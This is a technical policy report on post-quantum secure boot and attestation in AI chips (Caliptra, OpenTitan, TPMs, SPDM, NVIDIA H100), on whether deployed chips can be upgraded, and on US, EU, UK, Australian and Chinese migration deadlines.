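| Certificates | One elliptic-curve chain | A P-384 chain and an ML-DSA-87 chain |
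| Reporting protocol | SPDM with elliptic curves | Signs for SPDM software elsewhere on the chip, which needs version 1.4 for ML-DSA |

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip makers copy into their own designs. It has its own small processor, boot code and cryptographic accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, publishes the circuit designs and firmware, so outsiders can inspect them.

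A chip with Caliptra 1 may have post-quantum secure boot, but it can't have post-quantum attestation. Caliptra 1 could check LMS signatures on firmware, at first in software and later with an accelerator, but CHIPS Alliance made the check optional in the version 1.1 boot code. Its device identity used only P-384. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA-87 for both firmware and identity, according to the main specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Version 2.1, released in October 2025, added ML-KEM for key exchange.

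### Two kinds of signature at every boot

The boot code in version 2.1 requires both a classical and a post-quantum signature from the manufacturer. It also requires both from the chip's owner, such as a cloud company. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* boot specification sets out the check:

1. The boot code hashes the manufacturer's two lists of approved keys and compares the result with the 384-bit hash in the fuses.
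2. It confirms that the keys supplied with the firmware are on those lists and that nobody has revoked them by burning further fuses.
3. It checks the manufacturer's P-384 signature on a short header, then the LMS or ML-DSA signature on the same header. If either fails, it rejects the firmware.
4. It repeats the check with the owner's two signatures.
5. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which in turn contains the hashes of the two parts of the firmware. The boot code checks each hash in turn.

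Signing only the header keeps the number of slow signature checks small, no matter how large the firmware is. The boot code also rejects correctly signed firmware if its security version is lower than the minimum recorded in fuses.

The fused hash covers the P-384 list and one post-quantum list, so the manufacturer has to choose between LMS and ML-DSA before selling the chip. LMS is safer for boot code that nobody can patch, because the scheme doesn't rely on lattices.

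An LMS tree has a limited number of one-time keys, but Caliptra lets a manufacturer list up to 32 trees. With 32,768 keys each, they allow about a million signatures. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the trees in signing devices at different sites so that the manufacturer has a backup.

Engineers can unlock a Caliptra chip's debug port to examine its internals, so an attacker who could forge the unlock request might not need to forge firmware. In the mode where Caliptra runs secure boot for the whole chip, the boot code sends a random challenge and unlocks the port only if the reply has valid P-384 and ML-DSA-87 signatures.

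### Two identities from one secret

Each Caliptra chip has a 512-bit secret in its fuses, stored in scrambled form. At power-on, the boot code feeds the unscrambled secret through a one-way function and derives two seeds from the result, using a different text label for each. One seed produces a P-384 identity key and the other an ML-DSA-87 identity key. An attacker who used a quantum computer to recover the P-384 private key from its public key still couldn't derive the secret or the ML-DSA key from it.

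In the factory, the chip sends a certificate request for each of its two identity keys, and the manufacturer's certificate authority signs a certificate for each. The chip then extends the two certificate chains itself. The identity keys certify a second pair of keys, which also depend on random data that the owner can write into fuses. The second pair certifies a third, which depends on a hash of the first part of the firmware, and so on up to the keys that sign reports. Changing the firmware therefore changes the later keys.

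This arrangement protects attestation against quantum attacks only if the verifier requires the ML-DSA chain and doesn't accept the P-384 chain alone. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*, which covers the lattice accelerator, the designers kept elliptic curves because industry and government rules still require them during the transition.

*Proposed Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Amendment to 802.1AR-2018* (Fedorkow, Micciche et al., July 2025) would add the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA to the IEEE standard for the identity certificates that manufacturers install in devices.

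### Area, speed and leaks

A large AI chip has plenty of room for post-quantum cryptography. Bryankel reports that the complete Caliptra 2.1 subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in the cryptographic accelerators and the circuits that store and move keys. At four transistors per gate, the whole subsystem has about 6.6 million transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Its lattice accelerator, Adams Bridge, takes up 0.11 square millimetres in a 5-nanometre process, including about 60 kilobytes of memory.

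Boot time isn't much of a reason either. CHIPS Alliance says booting and creating the certificate chain takes under 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz. That figure may date from before ML-DSA, but the accelerator is so fast that ML-DSA should hardly change it. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that at 600 MHz, creating an ML-DSA key takes 26 microseconds, signing takes 61 and checking a signature takes 31. When firmware uses ML-DSA, the boot code creates three such keys, signs two certificates and checks four signatures. Even if each signature took four attempts, the total would be about a millisecond at 400 MHz.

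Small processors are much slower without an accelerator. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) gives signing times on the Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller core. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, takes 23 milliseconds with about 44 kilobytes of working memory and up to 72 milliseconds with less. ML-DSA-65 can run in 6.5 kilobytes but takes 145 milliseconds. The compact version of SLH-DSA takes 46 seconds per signature, which is too slow for attestation on such a processor, but checking firmware signatures with it is practical.

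A chip that signs with ML-DSA also has to stop its power use from revealing the key. In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh recovered secret keys from an October 2024 version of Adams Bridge, running on a programmable test chip, using 10,000 power measurements. The current version splits secrets into random pieces and shuffles the order of some operations. In tests with up to a million measurements, Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues found no first-order leakage (leakage visible at a single point in the measurements) in the critical circuits. Attacks that combine several points are harder but remain possible.

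CHIPS Alliance expects the rest of a large chip to produce so much electrical noise that only very well-resourced attackers could pick out Caliptra's signals. A hostile government with smuggled chips might be such an attacker.

### Small memories and slow buses

Caliptra firmware files start with an unsigned block of about 16.6 kilobytes that holds the keys and signatures. ML-DSA keys and signatures take up 14.4 kilobytes of it, while their P-384 equivalents take up only 384 bytes. If LMS is used instead of ML-DSA, the block stays the same size and most of its post-quantum space is empty.

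ML-DSA also makes other messages larger. The boot code reserves 512 bytes for a P-384 certificate request and 7,680 for an ML-DSA one. A signed request to unlock the debug port takes 7,500 bytes with ML-DSA and would take 280 without it. In one of its two modes, Caliptra 2.1 exchanges messages with the rest of the chip through a 16-kilobyte buffer, so one of these requests fills nearly half of it.

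According to an IETF draft on devices with little memory, a chip can't reduce certificates to a short seed as it can with private keys. For elliptic curves, CHIPS Alliance recommends keeping the signature from the chip's identity certificate in fuses, which takes 768 bits, and rebuilding the rest from a template. An ML-DSA-87 signature would need 37,016 bits, about 11 times as many as all the fuses on Caliptra's list combined. The manufacturer can keep the certificate in flash memory instead, since it isn't secret, but the chip or its host then needs that memory.

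A management controller on the server's circuit board may also collect the reports, often over a slow bus. At 400 kilobits per second, a common bus speed, sending the 41 kilobytes of ML-DSA-87 keys and signatures needed for an H100-style report would take at least 0.8 seconds. The elliptic-curve versions would take 0.02 seconds. The longer delay is tolerable once per boot but awkward if a regulator wants frequent checks.

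Hash-based certificates would be even larger. *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte* (2026) gives the size of a web server's certificate chain as 8–15 kilobytes with ML-DSA and 60–150 kilobytes with SLH-DSA, the hash-based scheme.

### SPDM 1.4

The chip also needs a protocol that can carry the new signatures. The industry group DMTF published version 1.4 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* on 15 May 2025. This version added ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange.

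DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) explains how a device can support old and new algorithms side by side. The device keeps its certificate chains in "banks", one for each signature algorithm, with up to eight chains in each. It might have one bank for P-256 and another for ML-DSA-87. When a connection starts, the two sides agree on an algorithm, which determines the bank the device uses.

In an SPDM session using ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the ciphertext and signature in the device's key-exchange reply total about 6.2 kilobytes, compared with 192 bytes for the P-384 equivalents. Since version 1.2, SPDM has let devices split long messages into chunks, so a device with a small buffer can still complete the exchange if both sides support chunking.

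SPDM 1.4 doesn't support hybrids. A session can use an elliptic-curve exchange or ML-KEM but not both, so the link between a CPU and a GPU would depend on one of them. To protect model weights with both, software would have to add its own layer of encryption inside the session. Attestation has a simpler workaround, since a verifier can request two reports over separate connections, one signed with ECDSA and one with ML-DSA, and reject the chip unless both are valid. Hybrids could come later, since DMTF's working group was still collecting ideas for version 1.5 in September 2025, according to SNIA's *SPDM Post-Quantum, Authorization, and Storage* (2025).

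DMTF (2026) announced in March that ISO and IEC had adopted SPDM 1.3.1 as an international standard. That version predates SPDM's support for post-quantum algorithms, so buyers can't assume that a product which follows the standard is quantum-safe.

### OpenTitan and the TPM

The non-profit company lowRISC maintains OpenTitan, another open root of trust. The company reports that OpenTitan's first production chip already uses SLH-DSA to check firmware. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes how the chip's one-time-programmable memory can hold either SLH-DSA or ECDSA root keys.

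Attestation is harder for this chip. Its main processor can run ML-DSA, but lowRISC wants signing done on a separate coprocessor that is better protected against power measurements. The first version of that coprocessor was designed for RSA and elliptic curves. *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* (2024) proposed extensions that made both lattice algorithms six to nine times faster while adding less than 2% to the full chip's logic cell count. For future versions, lowRISC has since fitted a protected form of ML-DSA into 16 kilobytes of program memory and 32 kilobytes of data memory.

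A trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip common in PCs and servers, stores the hashes that firmware sends it during boot and signs them on request, but it doesn't decide which firmware may run. In *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group announced a version of the TPM specification with ML-DSA for attestation keys and ML-KEM for endorsement keys, which identify the module. A server with such a TPM could produce quantum-resistant reports about its own boot while its GPUs still signed theirs with elliptic-curve keys.

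### Which AI chips have it?

The table separates the two features for the designs and products whose algorithms are documented.

| Design or product | Post-quantum secure boot | Post-quantum attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra 1 | Optional, with LMS | No |
| Caliptra 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes, with LMS or ML-DSA-87 | Yes, with ML-DSA-87 |
| OpenTitan, first production chip | Yes, with SLH-DSA | Needs new hardware for protected ML-DSA signing |
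| TPM 2.0, March 2026 specification | Not a TPM's job | Yes, with ML-DSA |
| NVIDIA H100 | No, the driver supplies an RSA-3072 signature | No, the driver supports only elliptic curves |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-7, 8 and 9, BlueField-3 and NVLink 6 switch | Not covered in NVIDIA's attestation guide | No, they use SPDM 1.1 |

The driver also passes an RSA signature to Blackwell GPUs, as the Linux kernel documentation shows. NVIDIA could upgrade secure boot and attestation at different times, because different processors inside the GPU handle them. According to slides from the MLSys conference, the Foundation Security Processor handles secure boot, a second processor handles the SPDM key exchange and a third handles attestation.

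NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the networking chips in the last row. These include the NVLink 6 switch, which connects Rubin-generation GPUs, so even some of NVIDIA's newest hardware reports through a version of SPDM three releases older than the post-quantum one. This doesn't show which algorithms the Rubin GPU itself uses.

According to the Caliptra specification, AMD has committed to using the design in its server chips, and Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in the chips they make for their own clouds. The specification doesn't mention Google's TPU, Microsoft's Maia or AMD's Instinct GPUs by name, and it doesn't give the version each company will use. NVIDIA is a founder of Caliptra but isn't listed as an adopter.

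Intel describes post-quantum resilience as a goal for its platforms in the coming years, in a statement published with StorageNewsletter's *Industry Standards Groups Advance Security with SPDM Standard*. Amazon and Huawei are neither founders of Caliptra nor on its list of adopters, so its design is not evidence of how Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend chips check firmware or sign reports.

A buyer can ask the manufacturer which version of Caliptra a chip contains and whether its fuses select LMS or ML-DSA. A regulator could check the fuse selection against the chip's signed reports, because the version 2.1 boot code includes it in the measurements those reports are based on.

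## Can AI chips already in use be upgraded?

Manufacturers can add post-quantum algorithms to many AI chips already in use by updating their firmware, but they can't change the boot code that decides which firmware to accept. Updates can protect secrets sent to a chip, but they can't fully protect its attestation reports, because anyone who can forge the manufacturer's boot signature could install firmware that produces false reports.

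How much this matters depends on how long old chips stay important. If AI computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, all the chips sold by the end of 2026 will provide less than 1% of the world's total in 2030. Smuggled and stockpiled chips may still matter even when their share is that small.

### What an update can change

NVIDIA still updates the firmware of its older servers. Its release notes for H100 and H200 systems, *Version 25.12.2*, list an update time of about 12 minutes for the tray that holds the GPUs.

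The link between the CPU and GPU is the best candidate for an upgrade. The GPU's half of the key exchange runs on a processor whose firmware usually comes with the driver, as Gu and colleagues explain. NVIDIA could therefore in principle add ML-KEM to both ends in one release, if that processor has enough memory. Earlier sessions would stay protected even if someone forged the boot signature years later, because false firmware installed in 2035 couldn't recover session keys that the GPU erased in 2028.

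No update can change a chip's read-only boot code or a key hash already burned into its fuses. Older boot code can check only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, so it couldn't check an ML-DSA signature even if someone burned the hash of an ML-DSA key into the chip. The greater length of post-quantum keys isn't a problem, because the fuses hold only a hash of the key, which is usually 32 or 48 bytes long whatever the key's length.

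### A chip that accepts only elliptic-curve signatures

Suppose a chip's boot code accepts only ECDSA signatures on P-384, the manufacturer releases firmware in 2028 that signs attestation reports with ML-DSA, and a CRQC exists in 2033. The same argument applies to an H100, which uses RSA-3072 at the boot step.

1. The attacker takes the manufacturer's public boot key from a firmware file and calculates the private key.
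2. They write false firmware that always reports the expected measurements, and sign it.
3. They load it onto their own chip. The boot code finds a valid signature and runs the firmware.
4. A verifier sends a nonce, and the chip returns a false report with a valid ML-DSA signature.

The last step is harder on chips such as the H100 that derive keys partly from a hash of the firmware. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in roots of trust, explains that modified firmware on these chips receives different keys. But the modified firmware can create a new ML-DSA key, and the attacker can forge an elliptic-curve certificate for it. A verifier that still trusts elliptic-curve certificates will accept the report.

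### Registering a post-quantum key in time

The verifier can prevent this by recording each chip's ML-DSA public key before a CRQC exists. The chip signs the new public key with its elliptic-curve key, whose signatures nobody can forge yet, and the verifier adds the new key to a list. After a set date, the verifier accepts only keys on the list. The list would be easy to store. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that NVIDIA had sold about 8.5 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by late 2025, and a 48-byte hash for each would take up about 400 megabytes in total.

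This works only under certain conditions:

- The fixed boot code has to do the mixing and then block access to the fused secret. Otherwise, false firmware could read the secret, mix in the hash of the genuine firmware and obtain the registered key.
- The fused secret has to be separate from the chip's elliptic-curve private key, because a CRQC could calculate that key from its public certificate.
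- The chip has to register again whenever an update changes its keys. Once a CRQC exists, the old certificates can't vouch for a new key, so the owner has to leave that part of the firmware unchanged or take the chip to an inspector.

Gu and colleagues' reconstruction of the H100 does not settle the first two points. NVIDIA would have to say whether early registration can work on its chips.

Even where registration fails to stop false firmware, it blocks forged certificates, as a list of keys from the factory would. It does not protect offline licence checks, because they have no verifier.

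### Spare fuses and version counters

Some chips can hold more than one boot key. NVIDIA's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* covers an embedded processor with several key slots. The owner can revoke the earlier keys but not the last one, and the processor accepts firmware signed with any key the owner hasn't revoked.

A spare key slot can delay a quantum attacker a little. The fuses hold only a hash of the spare public key, so the attacker can't start calculating the matching private key until the manufacturer publishes firmware signed with it. The calculation would then take about an hour and a half for P-384 or two weeks for RSA-3072 on the machines estimated earlier. An attacker who owns the chip can avoid this delay by leaving the old key in place.

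Some chips can still have fuses burned after sale. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics burn fuses to disable faulty memory channels, which also changes the measurements in attestation reports. But a fuse for memory repair can't store a boot key, and a new key wouldn't give the chip a new algorithm.

Version counters prevent a chip from returning to older firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that Hopper systems using confidential computing with firmware 1.8.0 or later can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. A counter could stop an attacker from reinstalling a genuine version that lacks post-quantum support, but not from installing forged firmware, because the forger chooses the version number.

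### A second check outside the GPU

On H100 boards with a separate Microchip controller, NVIDIA could update or replace the controller so that it also required an LMS signature on the GPU's firmware. A forged RSA signature would then no longer be enough to get firmware accepted.

This would help against an attacker who had broken into the server over a network, but someone with physical access to the board might bypass or replace the controller. The controller also needs a root of trust that resists forgery, or the attacker can first install false firmware on it. Microchip's *Secure Boot ROM and eFuse* shows why this is difficult, since nobody can modify the boot code or the fused boot key in another of the company's chip families.

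Espressif, which makes small processors for connected devices, has built a prototype that adds a post-quantum check to its existing secure boot (Espressif, 2026). The chip's read-only code still uses a classical signature to check the first software it loads. An attacker who could forge that signature could replace that software with a version that leaves out the post-quantum check.

Servers with an older TPM have a similar option. D'Onghia and Lioy propose that the operating system wrap the TPM's elliptic-curve report in a post-quantum signature, but they have not tested the design. It would protect reports from outsiders, but an operator who controlled the operating system could wrap a forged report in the same way. Mothukuri and Parizi point out that replacing the TPM is often impractical because manufacturers usually solder it to the motherboard. The manufacturer's signing equipment is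 easier to upgrade, and some models have already received post-quantum firmware.

### Shared secrets and physical custody

A regulator could also install a shared secret in each chip before a CRQC exists and use it instead of signatures. But false firmware could use the secret too, unless the hardware released it only to genuine firmware, so this approach has much the same weakness as early registration.

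Custody stops attackers from installing anything, so there is no need to tell genuine firmware from fake. A company can lock its servers, restrict who may update them and log every change. This protects the company from outsiders, but a foreign government has no reason to trust the company's own controls and would need inspectors or seals.

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, which makes registration and custody easier to organise. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so agreements with these five could cover most of the installed chips. The remaining chips, including any that smugglers hold, would be harder to reach. If nobody can upgrade or guard a chip, the surest remedy is to retire and destroy it.

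### Lessons from other fixed devices

In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA that let attackers calculate some private RSA keys from the public keys, much as a quantum computer would. It affected millions of TPMs, smart cards and login tokens. *Crypto Agility by Design* (Maciu, 2025) reports that manufacturers could patch TPMs with updatable firmware, but devices without it had to be replaced in a programme that took 18 months. Maciu works for PQShield, which sells updatable post-quantum designs, but the example does support the case for updatable hardware.

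AMD's server processors check a signature before loading microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the processor works. In 2024, Google researchers found that AMD had used an unsuitable function to hash its public key and the microcode. Anyone who knew one secret number could create a different public key with the same hash. AMD had copied that number from an example in a NIST publication and used it in every processor of the affected generations, so the researchers could sign microcode that the processors accepted.

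AMD could repair its faulty microcode signature check because a separate security processor starts before the main one. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) explains that AMD's update replaces the check before the main processor can load false microcode. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December. AMD says customers can confirm the fix through the processor's attestation report. But a full repair also needs new start-up firmware from each computer's maker, as Ubuntu warns, so some machines will not get it.

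An AI chip could be repaired in the same way if an updatable component ran before the weak check. But if that component relied on RSA or elliptic curves, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge updates to it too.

### How much computing power will old chips provide?

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 21 million AI chips sold from 2022 to late 2025. NVIDIA accounts for 9.5 million, Google 5.7 million, Amazon 3.5 million, Huawei 1.25 million and AMD 0.8 million. At the end of 2025, their combined computing power equaled that of roughly 20 million H100s, with the equivalent of about 16 million running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

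There is no agreed lifespan for these chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives it only as "several years" and describes many chips from 2023 or earlier as likely still in use. The calculation below assumes that no chips are ever retired, so it overstates the share that old chips will provide.

Total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, chips sold by the end of 2026 will provide about 1/119 of the total (1/3.3⁴) at the end of 2030 and about 1/46,000 (1/3.3⁹) at the end of 2035.

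| Growth after 2026 | Share at end of 2030 | Share at end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| 2-fold a year | 6% | 0.2% |
| Flat spending on chips | 15% | 3% |

The last row assumes each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, roughly the historical rate. If total computing power grows 3.3-fold in 2026, chips sold that year make up 70% of the total at year's end. If that total is set at 1, later sales add 0.7 × 1.3 in 2027, 0.7 × 1.3² in 2028 and so on. The total reaches 6.6 by 2030 and 30 by 2035.

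The 2035 figure in the first row is unrealistic as a forecast. It implies computing power equal to 3 trillion H100s, which at 700 watts each would use about a hundred times as much energy as the world uses today. Epoch AI expects growth to slow unless AI transforms the economy, because annual spending is already approaching $1 trillion.

The date when manufacturers stop selling chips with classical boot keys matters more than the number already sold. If they all stop at the end of 2028 instead of 2026, the older chips' share in 2030 rises from 0.8% to 9% with 3.3-fold annual growth, and from 15% to 47% with flat spending.

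### Smuggled and stockpiled chips

A small share of world computing power can still be a large amount. OpenAI's data centres had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, so a stockpile of that many chips would match the company's total at that time. The chips would be just as fast in 2035, and better algorithms could let their owner do more with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists such efficiency gains among the main threats to governing AI through its hardware.

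Owners who can't legally buy newer chips also have a strong reason to keep old ones. An H100 costs about $25,000, while the electricity to run it at full power for a year costs about $600 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $1,200 with the data centre's overheads. Export controls alone can't detect chips diverted through third countries, as Ansari notes, so the size of these owners' stockpiles is uncertain.

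A quantum computer would add little to what a smuggler can do with chips already sold. A smuggled H100 runs without a licence today, and its owner can refuse any update that would require one. Forged signatures would mainly help the chip pass location checks. The risk is more serious for future chips that check for a licence but still use RSA or elliptic-curve boot keys, because breaking one of those keys could unlock a stockpile of otherwise unusable chips.

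## What do governments require, and by when?

Governments have set deadlines between 2027 and 2035 for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but none is specific to AI chips. The strictest apply to US federal agencies, and affect chip makers and AI companies only as suppliers. A company that trains models on its own hardware and sells nothing to a government has no deadline to meet.

### Civilian agencies in the United States

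President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026. It requires agencies to give "high-value assets" and "high-impact systems" post-quantum key exchange by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. These are the civilian systems whose failure or exposure would do the most damage. The order's number here follows the official journal, the Federal Register (2026); The Hacker News (2026) gives it as 14409.

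Two days later, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, issued memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). The memorandum divides the work into five phases. Agencies list their cryptography in 2026–2027, run pilots in 2027–2028, then meet the order's two deadlines, and convert everything else by 2035.

A 2022 presidential memorandum set the 2035 date for the whole government, so the order moves the deadline for the most sensitive systems four to five years earlier. M-26-15 replaces a 2022 OMB memo. According to an update to *White House Memo Urges Federal Agencies to Prepare for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022), the main change is that agencies must now provide a migration plan instead of a prioritised inventory.

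NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547; Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) covers the algorithms themselves. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). Organisations may still use a deprecated algorithm, but at their own risk.

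The 2024 draft of IR 8547 applied the 2030 date only to weaker keys, such as RSA-2048, and left RSA-3072 and P-384 acceptable until 2035. The final version deprecates every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). This change matters for AI chips because an H100 checks its firmware with RSA-3072 and probably signs its reports with P-384.

### National security systems and CNSA 2.0

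The order exempts national security systems, which handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. They follow the NSA's CNSA 2.0 list, which requires:

- AES-256 for encryption
- SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing
- ML-KEM-1024 for key exchange
- ML-DSA-87 for signatures, with LMS and XMSS also allowed for software and firmware

The web's usual hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, doesn't qualify because it uses a smaller version of ML-KEM. In guidance from December 2024, the NSA also excluded SLH-DSA and the versions of LMS and XMSS in which one tree signs the roots of others. OpenTitan's SLH-DSA firmware check therefore wouldn't qualify, while Caliptra can use LMS or ML-DSA-87. To sign with LMS at several sites, a manufacturer would have to put each site's tree on the chip's list of approved keys, which Caliptra allows.

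From 2027, new commercial systems for national security use must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms, and by 2030 agencies must phase out older systems that can't, according to a 1 October press release from the NSA (2026). The 2024 guidance makes CNSA 2.0 algorithms compulsory by the end of 2031 unless the NSA notes an exception.

Firmware signing has an earlier timetable. In its original 2022 schedule, the NSA asked vendors to support and prefer the new signatures by 2025 and use them exclusively by 2030. It gave cloud services and operating systems until 2033.

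On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) told owners and vendors to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It listed firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust among the first things to fix, because agencies may be unable to update them after purchase. Officials see no immediate threat, according to Otto, but the first purchasing deadline is 1 January 2027.

The civilian order instead puts key exchange first and signatures a year later. That sequence is right for secrets that someone could record today and decrypt later, but it works less well for a chip's boot signature, because the manufacturer has to choose the algorithm years before the chip goes into service. An agency could buy a GPU with an RSA boot check in 2029 without missing any deadline and then have to replace it two years later. Vought tries to prevent this by telling agencies to include post-quantum upgrades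 in their normal hardware replacement schedules.

### Britain, Europe, Australia and China

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its timetable in March 2025. Organisations should finish finding their vulnerable cryptography and write a plan by 2028, convert their most important systems by 2031, and convert the rest by 2035. The timetable is guidance, though regulators can refer to it.

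In June 2025, the EU's member states agreed on a roadmap for switching to quantum-safe cryptography. Every country should start by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and convert as many of the rest as feasible by 2035. By the end of 2030, software and firmware updates should also be quantum-safe by default. The deadline for updates is the most relevant European date for chip makers, but it isn't binding.

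Australia has the shortest timetable for a general migration. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, wants organisations to have a plan by the end of 2026, begin the transition by the end of 2028 and stop using RSA and elliptic curves by the end of 2030.

China is choosing its own algorithms. In February 2025, its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals worldwide for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. The call sets no deadline for migration. China's current public-key standard, SM2, uses elliptic curves, so Shor's algorithm would break it too. The US order directs the State Department to persuade other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms, but a chip maker that sells in both markets may eventually need to support both countries' algorithms.

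### The deadlines side by side

| Rule | Dates | Scope | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14412 and M-26-15 | Key exchange by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031, the rest by 2035 | Civilian agencies, most sensitive systems first | Binding on agencies |
| US contractor rule | End of 2030 | "Covered contractors" | Not in force; the order requires a proposal by 19 December 2026 |
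| NIST IR 8547 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Users of NIST's standards | Guidance; agencies' plans must follow it |
| CNSA 2.0, purchases and use | New systems from 2027; unsupported ones out by 2030; general use by end of 2031 | US national security systems | Binding, with exceptions |
| CNSA 2.0, firmware signing | Preferred by 2025, exclusive by 2030 | US national security systems | The NSA's schedule for the binding list |
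| UK timetable | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Mainly government, large organisations and critical infrastructure | Guidance |
| EU roadmap | End of 2026, 2030 and 2035 | Member states | Recommendation |
| Australian timetable | End of 2026, 2028 and 2030 | Government, and organisations that follow its security manual | Government security policy; advice to others |
| China's call for algorithms | No migration date | Cryptographers submitting designs | None |

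Canada and Japan also have milestones between 2028 and 2030, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft aim to complete their migrations in 2029, before any government requires it. Microsoft's target is four years earlier than its previous one.

### Which rules reach AI hardware?

The US order applies to information systems, not to components. A GPU comes under the order if an agency uses it in a high-impact system, for example to run a model on sensitive records, but not if it is in a private training cluster. Neither the order nor M-26-15 mentions AI chips or model weights.

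In M-26-15's appendix on technical implementation, Vought writes that device attestation "must be migrated to PQC algorithms to prevent device spoofing". His example is the TPM, but a GPU's signed report serves the same purpose. An agency that relied on such reports to decide which machines may receive sensitive data would have good reason to include GPUs in its plan.

Agencies should prioritize systems with data that will still be sensitive in 2030, and re-encrypt long-lived data under keys protected by post-quantum algorithms. Model weights can count as such data, for example if a civilian agency holds a model trained on medical records.

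In the appendix, Vought advises agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys, without giving a reason. This conflicts with some designs for AI governance, because preinstalled AES keys are one of the few ways to make an off-switch or a link between data centres quantum-resistant without new public-key algorithms. The advice probably reflects how hard it is to distribute shared keys across a large government, and it wouldn't bind a chip maker.

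Agencies buy cloud services through FedRAMP, a security approval programme, and M-26-15 puts the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War in charge of migrating approved providers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five companies that own most AI computing power, sell through it. They have to convert the services agencies use, but may well find it easier to buy one kind of chip for all their customers than to keep two.

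CISA also publishes a list of product categories in which agencies should buy only post-quantum products, as Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains. Such purchasing rules put pressure on manufacturers even when the law regulates only the buyer.

The contractor rule could reach furthest. Under the order, the officials who write federal purchasing rules have 180 days to propose requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. The order doesn't define the term, which could cover only systems that handle government data or extend to the internal networks of every AI developer that sells to an agency. It also sets one deadline for all the standards, so contractors might have to replace their signature algorithms a year before the agencies they work for.

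### AI laws and chip-security bills

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both address the security of model weights, but neither mentions quantum computers or specifies a cryptographic algorithm. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

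The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is more specific. It calls for encrypting unreleased weights with at least 256-bit security, keeping the encryption keys in a TPM, and using attested confidential computing where appropriate. AES-256 meets the 256-bit standard. But a developer could follow all three measures and still depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, because most TPMs and all H100s use it for attestation.

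The version of the pending Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March also sets no cryptographic standard for its "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department could add one when it writes the detailed rules. If it doesn't, exporters could meet the requirement with location checks that use elliptic-curve cryptography, on chips that will still be running in the 2030s.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may do more to secure chips than any AI law. From December 2027, it applies in full to hardware and software sold in the EU, including processors with security functions. Manufacturers must protect data with "state of the art" mechanisms and normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or face fines. The act doesn't mention post-quantum cryptography, but a regulator could reasonably decide that the state of the art includes it by 2030.

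### A chip designed in 2026

Suppose a company designs an AI chip in 2026 with the same cryptography as an H100. The chip's boot code accepts only RSA-3072, and its firmware uses elliptic curves for attestation and key exchange. The company sells it in January 2028, and buyers expect to run it until December 2033.

A US intelligence agency generally couldn't buy it for a classified system, because the 2027 purchasing rule would already apply. If the agency got an exception, it would still have to phase out by 2030 any equipment that can't support the new algorithms.

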